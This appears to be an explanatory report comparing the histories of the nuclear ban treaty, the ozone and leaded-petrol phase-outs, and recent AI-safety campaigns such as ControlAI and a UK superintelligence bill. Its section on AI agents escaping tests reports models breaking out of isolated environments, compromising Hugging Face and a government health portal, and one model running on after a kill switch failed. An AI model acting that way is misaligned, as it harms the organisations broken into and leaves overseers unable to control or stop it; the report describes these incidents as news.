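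The review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed on a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They set up a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and others willing to help, but put off creating an international trust fund. The declaration rejects nuclear deterrence as mistaken. It calls on all countries to join the treaty, and on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as they adopt AI.

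All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Jiji Press reports that Japan and the NATO countries sent no observers, although Germany, Norway and two other NATO members had done so in 2022. Membership is also growing slowly. The United Nations counted 73 members in February 2025, and there were 75 at the end of 2026.

### Arsenals and arms control in 2026

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is about a sixth of the 1986 peak. Most of the fall came after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia retired weapons they no longer wanted, some under treaties with each other.

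This total is likely to start rising again. The number of warheads available for use has already risen by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The United States and Russia own about 83% of these. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, most of them American or Russian, are on missiles that can launch at short notice.

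Agreements limiting the weapons have also been ending. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. A UN official said this left the largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

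In May 2026, the NPT review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) mentions disputes among a handful of countries, including Iran and the United States. Negotiators had already weakened the draft by removing or softening language on subjects including the urgency of disarmament and a successor to New START (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*).

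### Paying to reduce the risk

The media owner Ted Turner and the former US senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001, and Turner promised it $250 million. It lobbies governments and publishes research, but it has also paid for practical work that governments could not or would not fund. It now works on biological dangers as well, so its focus is broader than the freeze campaign's was.

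The Nuclear Threat Initiative's best-known early project was at Vinča, a research institute near Belgrade with about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly two bombs. The institute had poor security, and the Yugoslav government was willing to give up the uranium if someone also helped deal with the radioactive waste at the site. The US State Department could pay to move the uranium but lacked the authority to pay for dealing with the waste. The Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $5 million for the waste work, and in August 2002 the uranium went to Russia.

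Money solved only one problem. Several governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, still had to do the rest:

- The Yugoslav government agreed to the removal and provided more than a thousand soldiers and police to guard the convoy.
- The United States paid for the transport and led much of the diplomacy.
- Russia supplied the aircraft and accepted the uranium, which it could dilute until it was useless for bombs.
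- The IAEA checked and sealed the material before it left.

The organisation can reasonably claim that the uranium would have stayed longer without its money. It may also have achieved more than the removal of two bombs' worth of uranium, because the case showed Congress that a legal restriction was hindering urgent work. In 2004 the US government started a larger programme to remove such material from research sites around the world. But many officials had wanted one since the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the organisation was probably one of several influences.

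The fuel bank was more ambitious. A country that wants nuclear power needs enriched uranium, and a plant that makes it can also make material for bombs. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered the IAEA $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, to create a reserve of reactor fuel. A country that lost its supply for political reasons could buy from it and would have less reason to build its own plant. The offer required governments to contribute another $100 million.

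They took until 2009 to find the money. The United States gave almost $50 million, and the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates supplied most of the rest. The IAEA's governing board approved the bank in 2010, although some developing countries worried that it would lead to limits on their right to enrich uranium. Kazakhstan provided the site, and Russia and China agreed to let the fuel cross their territory. The bank received its 90 tonnes of uranium in late 2019, thirteen years after the offer.

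No country is known to have used the bank, though it may reassure governments without selling anything. But countries that want their own enrichment plants often have motives besides a secure fuel supply, such as prestige or the option of building a bomb later. Iran, for example, continued to enrich uranium after the bank opened. Although the Nuclear Threat Initiative could pay for the bank, it could not persuade every government to rely on it.

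## Who got ozone-destroying chemicals and leaded petrol phased out?

Nuclear weapons remain because the governments that own them want to keep them, but two dangers from consumer products have almost disappeared. Countries have stopped making nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no country still officially sells leaded petrol for cars. Thomas Midgley, an American chemist at General Motors, helped create both dangers. In 1921 he found that a lead compound prevented "knock", the badly timed burning of fuel that damages engines. In 1928 he developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer coolant for refrigerators.

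### The first warning about CFCs

By the early 1970s companies were using CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The gases were popular because they don't burn, have low toxicity and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom may destroy tens of thousands of them. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

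When Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, nobody had yet measured any loss. Within months, in November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a group of American environmental lawyers, petitioned the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFCs in spray cans. The Commission refused for lack of evidence. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported Molina and Rowland, and in 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all CFC spray cans. By then many customers had stopped buying them, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants, some of which were cheaper.

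Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted CFC sprays, but most of Europe did much less, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980 but stopped pursuing them under President Ronald Reagan. NRDC sued the agency in 1984. Under the settlement, the EPA had to propose new rules by May 1987, or explain why none were needed, and make a final decision by that November. American companies now faced possible limits at home that would not apply to their foreign competitors.

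### How governments reached the Montreal Protocol

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), led by the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, had been bringing governments together on ozone since the late 1970s. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to any cuts. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The Survey had measured ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

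The ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists did not establish its cause until just after the treaty negotiations ended. Negotiators officially set the hole aside and relied on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. The hole probably influenced them anyway, because it showed that ozone could disappear much faster than forecast.

The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for deep cuts. The European Community, whose members included large producers in Britain and France, wanted little more than a cap. Tolba held private meetings with the heads of the main delegations and gave them his own draft to argue over. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

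The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, spent years disputing the science. Around 1980 it largely stopped looking for substitutes because nobody would pay more for them. In September 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit, and it had good commercial reasons to do so. NRDC's settlement could lead to rules that applied only in the US, while a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that few other firms could develop.

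The second step came after the treaty. On 4 March 1988 DuPont told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This helped governments agree in 1990 to end production completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

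NRDC was probably necessary for the American timetable, because the EPA had shown no sign of setting one itself. But NRDC worked on many issues rather than one, and its lawsuit could bind only the American government. The treaty also needed the scientists, Tolba, the American negotiators and, to a lesser extent, DuPont.

### Trade rules and a fund for holdouts

Under an ordinary environmental treaty, a country that did not join could have kept using cheap CFCs, and its factories could have undercut those in member countries. The Montreal Protocol removed this advantage by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling CFCs to them, and then stop importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The treaty also allowed for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, though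 members later decided that this was impractical.

A country with no CFC factories would therefore lose its supply by staying out, and a country with factories would lose its customers. Each new member shrank the remaining market, so the disadvantage of staying out kept growing. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was believable because carrying it out would benefit members by protecting their industries from outside competition. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992.

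The threat worked less well on China and India. Both could make their own CFCs, and both had enormous home markets where few families yet owned a refrigerator. They also objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but neither country thought this was enough.

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it, and it covers poor countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-destroying chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol, which China did in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent several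 billion dollars.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. A government loses no trade by staying outside the nuclear weapons ban and gains no money by joining it, and landmine campaigners had only modest aid to offer. Governments and UNEP created the protocol's trade rules and fund, and no campaign could have supplied either. A private donor might have paid for part of the fund, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative did for the fuel bank, but could not have closed any country's market.

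Campaigners did help bring one substitute for CFCs, hydrocarbons, into household refrigerators. Chemical companies were replacing CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1992 Greenpeace paid a struggling East German factory to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead, and then collected tens of thousands of advance orders from the public. Larger manufacturers had dismissed the design as unsafe but soon adopted it, and it is now common in homes around the world.

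### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Their air samples from remote stations around the world pointed to a new source in eastern Asia.

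In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit that investigates environmental crime, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another group of scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

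The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal factories and prosecuted some of the people responsible. By 2019 worldwide CFC-11 emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase. The investigators probably sped this up by naming an industry and a motive, which could not be learned from air samples. But they would not have known to look without the scientists, and only the Chinese authorities could shut the factories. Some of the illegal gas is still in the foam and will leak out over decades.

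### How far the ozone layer has recovered

*Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports that countries have banned nearly 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals. Ozone recovers slowly because these gases last so long. Their concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

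The ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles in 2026, its largest size in a decade, after being one of the smallest in 2025. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that scientists at NOAA and NASA blamed an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic, and still expected the hole to recover by the 2070s. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still contained as much of the ozone-destroying gases as in 2000.

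A gap in the treaty may be slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that companies are still allowed to use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. The actual share is higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

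Members have closed gaps in the treaty before. In 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs, which it did not originally cover. According to WMO, 164 countries have ratified this change, which it expects to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Forty years without independent research on lead

People had known since ancient times that lead was poisonous, and the makers of leaded petrol had an early warning in 1924, when workers at their factories began to hallucinate and several died. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a one-day government conference the next year at which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public understood the danger. A government committee then found no reason to ban it but asked for long-term public research. That research never happened, and for about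 forty years the companies that sold the additive paid for nearly all the studies of it.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, broke this monopoly after starting on a different problem, the age of the Earth. He was measuring lead in rocks to calculate it, and lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He went on to test ice from Greenland and ancient human remains, and he and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

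The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, had argued that lead was harmless at common levels because everyone had some. Patterson answered in a 1965 article that a level could be typical without being natural or safe. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. According to Needleman and Gee, men from the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, offered Patterson money for research that would favour them. After he refused, he lost two major research contracts, and members of his university's board asked the head of his department to dismiss him.

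Herbert Needleman, an American doctor, then studied lead's effects on children by collecting their baby teeth, as researchers in St. Louis had done to look for fallout. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that schoolchildren with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, and that their teachers found them more distracted. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. The lead industry tried for years to discredit him, without success.

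### How the United States took lead out of petrol

American regulators acted against leaded petrol before Needleman published that study, mostly because of other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and carmakers planned to meet that requirement with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of whether lead harmed people.

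The EPA also wanted to reduce lead in the petrol that older cars used, which required a health argument. It gave the work to Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who were both in their first full-time jobs. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that a senior official called them sacrificial lambs. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and other government departments opposed the rule.

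The regulators thought Patterson was probably right, but they did not base the rule on his work because they could not link it to a particular amount of lead in petrol and expected the industry to attack it in court. Instead, they collected evidence from many scientists that lead from exhaust settled in dust and soil, which small children swallow.

NRDC also asked a federal court to make the EPA decide whether to regulate lead in petrol, and in October 1973 the court gave the agency 30 days. The EPA issued its rule on 6 December, intending to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980. The Ethyl Corporation sued and at first won, but a larger panel of judges upheld the rule in 1976.

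Bridbord and Hanson give NRDC much of the credit for this, although they had already been working on the rule for almost two years. The lawsuit probably sped up the decision and might have saved it, since the oil crisis that autumn gave the government an excuse to delay.

The rule survived because other people kept defending it. In the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was looking for regulations to weaken, an EPA analyst named Joel Schwartz showed how closely children's blood lead followed the use of leaded petrol, and the agency tightened the limits instead. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* reports that leaded petrol contained an average of about 2.2 grams of lead per gallon before 1970, 1.0 in 1981 and less than 0.1 in 1987. From the late 1970s to around 2000, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre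 of blood fell by 98%. The reduction of lead in petrol was probably the main reason, though safer paint and food cans also contributed.

### The Campaign for Lead-free Air

Britain is a better test of what a single-issue organisation can add, because one led the last part of the campaign there. In January 1982 the property developer Godfrey Bradman founded the Campaign for Lead-free Air (CLEAR) with £250,000 of his own money. He hired Des Wilson, who had made his name running the housing charity Shelter. CLEAR demanded that all lead be removed from petrol, and the government agreed in April 1983.

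Others had campaigned against leaded petrol before CLEAR. The Independent's *Change at the pumps* names the chemist Derek Bryce-Smith, who began in the late 1960s, and Jill Runnette, who led the Campaign Against Lead in Petrol in the 1970s. The government had also already decided, in May 1981, to cut the maximum lead content of petrol from 0.4 to 0.15 grams per litre by the end of 1985. This would reduce emissions to about a third of their 1970s level, and CLEAR campaigned to eliminate that remaining third.

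CLEAR had a single demand and a wide range of supporters, as the Big Ask later did in campaigning for a climate law. The Oxford Lead Symposium lists mothers' groups, trade unions, environmental health officers and five political parties among CLEAR's supporters. In February 1982 The Times published a leaked letter in which the government's chief medical officer had warned that lead in petrol was probably harming many children's intelligence. CLEAR also held a scientific conference where Needleman and other researchers presented their evidence.

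Ministers resisted for more than a year. Wilson (1989) recalls that on the day CLEAR began, two of them wrote to every MP saying its demands were unrealistic. As late as 14 March 1983, a transport minister mentioned the letters CLEAR was inspiring but kept to the existing plan, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. The number of letters was not always large. One department received 130 in the weeks after CLEAR asked its supporters to write in May 1982, compared with 75 in the nearly five months before (Hansard).

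### What CLEAR added to the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a permanent panel of independent experts, published its report on 18 April 1983. The environment secretary, Tom King, accepted its recommendation on petrol the same afternoon. Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006), in *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, credit the report with changing the government's mind. Lawton chaired the Commission when they wrote this. Wilson, who had run CLEAR, insists that Britain would not have decided in 1983 to go unleaded without Bradman.

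The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution explains in *Lead in the Environment* (1983) that it asked for views on possible topics in September 1981, four months before CLEAR began, so CLEAR did not prompt the study. The Commission first planned to cover lead as one of several subjects in a wider report, but later decided to publish on lead separately and sooner because no other subject on its list caused nearly as much public anxiety. It also acknowledged that CLEAR and similar groups had made the public more aware of lead. CLEAR therefore probably helped to bring the report forward and give it more attention.

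CLEAR had much less influence on the argument. Its main claim was that small amounts of lead were damaging children's minds. The Commission thought any such effects were small, and said it had reached its conclusion without judging the question. It argued instead that the safety margin was too narrow, because the average person in Britain had about a quarter of the blood lead at which poisoning could occasionally appear. Petrol was not the largest source of lead for most people, but the government could control it centrally. Removing the lead would cost little compared with the savings expected from more efficient engines.

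This let ministers accept CLEAR's demand while rejecting its reasons. According to Hansard, King praised the Commission for balancing the arguments after "the loud shouts and cries by various lobbyists". When an MP said that lead was seriously affecting children's intelligence, King dismissed the statement as rubbish. Another MP told him that CLEAR had been fully vindicated.

The Commission's reports did not usually get such a quick response. Wilson recalls that the same department once took seven years to answer one. The 1983 report also recommended banning lead shot, which poisons birds, once substitutes were available, but a British government did not announce a general ban until 2025. The comparison is imperfect because lead shot harmed far fewer people, but it suggests that CLEAR made the petrol decision more urgent, especially as an election was approaching and the Labour opposition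 had promised to remove the lead.

Other countries were also moving towards unleaded petrol. The United States, Japan and Australia had adopted it or were about to, and German carmakers asked their government that same week to do the same. Germany wanted catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol, to protect its forests from acid rain. In 1985 the European Community required its members to make unleaded petrol available by October 1989. Wilson claimed that without the campaign Britain would not have had a single gallon on sale in early 1989. This could be true but is hard to believe, since oil companies would have been preparing for the deadline.

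Without CLEAR, the decision may well have come later than 1983, though probably only by a year or two. Britain's support then made the European rule easier to pass. But little changed at the pumps until 1987, when the government began to tax unleaded petrol less. The Oxford Lead Symposium points out that leaded petrol stayed on general sale until 2000, seventeen years after CLEAR's victory.

### Ending leaded petrol everywhere

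In 2002 more than 100 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, still used leaded petrol. After a UN summit in Johannesburg that year, UNEP and a group of governments, oil and car companies and non-profits formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles. The partnership adapted its work to each country. It might help to test children's blood in one, and advise a refinery or persuade drivers that unleaded petrol would not damage their engines in another.

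Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol by the beginning of 2006. The partnership had hoped to finish everywhere by the end of 2008, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, but Afghanistan, Myanmar and North Korea did not stop until 2014, which left Algeria, Iraq and Yemen. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, and UNEP announced the end of leaded petrol for road vehicles the next month.

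One reason for the delay was that Innospec, the renamed Associated Octel, which had opposed CLEAR, was still selling the additive. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in British and American courts to charges that included bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq, where it wanted to keep selling the additive. The LEAD Group, an Australian organisation that campaigns on lead alone, wrote to the businessman Richard Branson in 2007 and President Barack Obama in 2011, asking them to help stop Innospec from making it. Leaded petrol remained on sale for ten years after the second letter.

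UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The figure is very rough, but even a small part of it would be a large success. Many people are still exposed to lead from other sources:

- Many small propeller aircraft burn leaded petrol, which the United States aims to replace by the end of 2030.
- Car batteries contain most of the lead in use today, and careless recycling poisons workers and their neighbours.
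- Companies still sell lead paint in many countries, and old paint and pipes remain in buildings almost everywhere.
- Some cookware, pottery glazes, cosmetics, toys and traditional medicines contain lead.
- Soil near busy roads still holds lead from old exhaust.

### What the two successes had in common

In both cases, scientists could measure the danger and see it fall. Blood tests showed whether children had absorbed lead, and air samples revealed illegal CFCs that no government had reported. Somebody had to pay for these routine measurements, often before anyone knew what they would find. The United States tracked children's blood lead throughout its phase-out. Britain stopped its regular monitoring just as drivers began to switch to unleaded petrol, so nobody knows exactly how much British children benefited.

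Substitutes also mattered, but having one was not enough. Engineers knew in the 1920s that adding alcohol to petrol prevented knock, as lead did, and Midgley had driven a car on the mixture in 1921. General Motors and its partners expected to earn far more from lead. They chose it and later denied that any alternative existed. Companies stopped resisting only when switching became affordable or profitable. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters, and DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs.

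This also helps explain why neither campaign faced the problem Gamson found in protest groups that tried to displace their opponents. Oil companies could sell petrol without lead, and DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs. The Ethyl Corporation and Associated Octel depended much more on lead, and they fought the phase-out hardest and longest.

Both products came from a small number of companies. Regulators could watch a few factories instead of millions of drivers or refrigerator owners, and one company's change of policy could affect the whole market. But being so few also made it easier for the lead producers to control research on lead for forty years. The illegal CFC-11 was harder to stop because it came from small, scattered workshops.

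The work also took much longer than most campaigns last. CLEAR won its decision in little more than a year, and Wilson soon moved on to other causes. Officials then had to change European law, adjust taxes and wait for drivers to replace their cars. The partnership on leaded petrol took nineteen years. The ozone treaty has a permanent secretariat, a fund that governments refill every three years, and a panel that reviews the science at least every four years. The landmine treaty, by contrast, relies on campaigners for much of its monitoring. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest review. Scientists will have to keep measuring until at least the 2070s, a century after Molina and Rowland published their warning.

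## What have focused campaigns on AI achieved so far?

Most campaigns to stop dangerous AI began in 2023 or later, so it is too early to expect them to have finished. Leaded petrol took almost a century to disappear, and the ozone treaty is nearly forty years old. The AI campaigns have already produced signatures, debates, bills and local votes, some of which are much closer than others to becoming a rule that people obey.

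The first campaign to become famous was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on several large risks, published in March 2023. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

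The letter drew attention, and reporters and politicians began to discuss whether companies should slow down, which few of them had considered before. But ChatGPT had come out only four months earlier, so AI would have been in the news anyway. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The letter may have contributed to both, but neither was what its signatories had asked for.

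### ControlAI's signatures in Parliament

The best-documented campaign since then is the one run in Britain by ControlAI, a non-profit that works only to prevent superintelligence. In December 2024 it began writing to politicians it had never met to offer briefings. lgonza and a co-author report in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that about three staff worked on Parliament and held more than 160 meetings over the next sixteen months. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

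Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they had a meeting, about 48.5% signed afterwards. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, they would account for only about 78 signatures, so many others must have signed without needing to be persuaded in person. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which added only five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails.

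The statement's signatories ask for much less than ControlAI wants. They note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They say superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban, and a politician could sign it without expecting extinction. Labour made that promise of regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, so Labour MPs could sign without disagreeing with their party. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for prohibiting superintelligence.

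Recruitment also slowed. According to California Insider, ControlAI passed 100 signatories in December 2025, which works out at about eight a month in the first year. Over the next five months it gained about five a month.

Some of the signatories later raised the issue in Parliament. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Other groups had similar results. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, helped prepare a Commons debate on AI safety, according to Westminster Brief.

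In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors from three parties went further by proposing an amendment to a government cyber security bill. It would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's part in the proposal. Members of the House of Lords later put forward similar amendments. The government rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the same systems elsewhere.

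ControlAI has also begun work abroad. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, which led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices with little more than one full-time employee.

### How the campaign compares with eight others

The assessment by lgonza and the co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns:

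| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on politicians | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | Backed a bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 | Backed a referendum |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3 to 5 | Joined a group |
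| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 2 at most, informal | Signed open letters |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1 to 3 | Signed a pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Signed a pledge |
| Results UK (global poverty) | More than 375 | 40 years | 6 to 8 | Joined parliamentary groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | Signed a motion |

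The assessment concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of the nine campaigns, but this depends on counting MPs and peers together. About half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories are peers, who never face an election. If we count only MPs, ControlAI gained about three a month, much the same as Zero Hour, while the People's Pledge gained about seven and the Big Ask nearly ten.

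ControlAI's total per year of staff time is also within Zero Hour's range. However, Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters, and Parliament had declared a climate emergency before the campaign began. When ControlAI started, only one serving legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI's results are impressive mainly because so few politicians had heard its argument before.

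The comparison comes from two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the figures and had a chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. They also chose well-known campaigns that had mostly done well, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI. The Big Ask ended in a law, and the People's Pledge got the referendum it wanted, although it was far from the only cause. ControlAI, by contrast, had won no binding rule by the end of 2026.

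According to the assessment, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology between October 2024 and December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, ministers met Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind 37 times, and all organisations from outside the industry combined 28 times. Talking to companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI was mostly trying to reach backbenchers, whose meetings don't have to be disclosed. But ministers decide what the government proposes, and they seem to have heard very little directly from the campaign.

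### AI agents escape from their tests

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. MeriTalk reports that the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta acknowledged a similar case. The causes varied, and Mondaq (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had apparently not been trying to escape, since Anthropic and a company testing them had left internet access open through a misunderstanding.

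In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health portal in June, and OpenAI admitted to incidents involving American government agencies. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the heads of the four leading AI laboratories that month publicly endorsed a slowdown for the first time. They had not done so as a group when 30,000 people asked for a pause in 2023.

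An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, also resigned, saying that AI companies were acting irresponsibly and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) credits his resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention.

### The superintelligence bill

On 8 September, after the first of these disclosures but before most of the others, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, much as Friends of the Earth drafted its own climate bill in 2005.

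ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get around the human authorities responsible for that security. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence. The bill provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", meaning technologies and resources that could help someone build such a system, and for banning some of them. It would also have Britain work towards an international prohibition.

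Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement. The number of signatories is also encouraging for the campaign, because it was not much lower than the 93 Westminster politicians who had backed the milder request by May.

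On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures on national security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models there. A lawyer whom Breese quotes said this overstated the law. A developer that copies protected work without a licence risks being sued by the owners, but the law does not forbid it to train a model.

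The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November, but did not get it. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) at one stage listed it twelfth of 28 bills for that day. MPs have only five hours for such bills on a Friday and usually spend them on the first few. The rest can advance only if nobody objects. A later version of the list omits the bill, probably because Sobel had postponed it.

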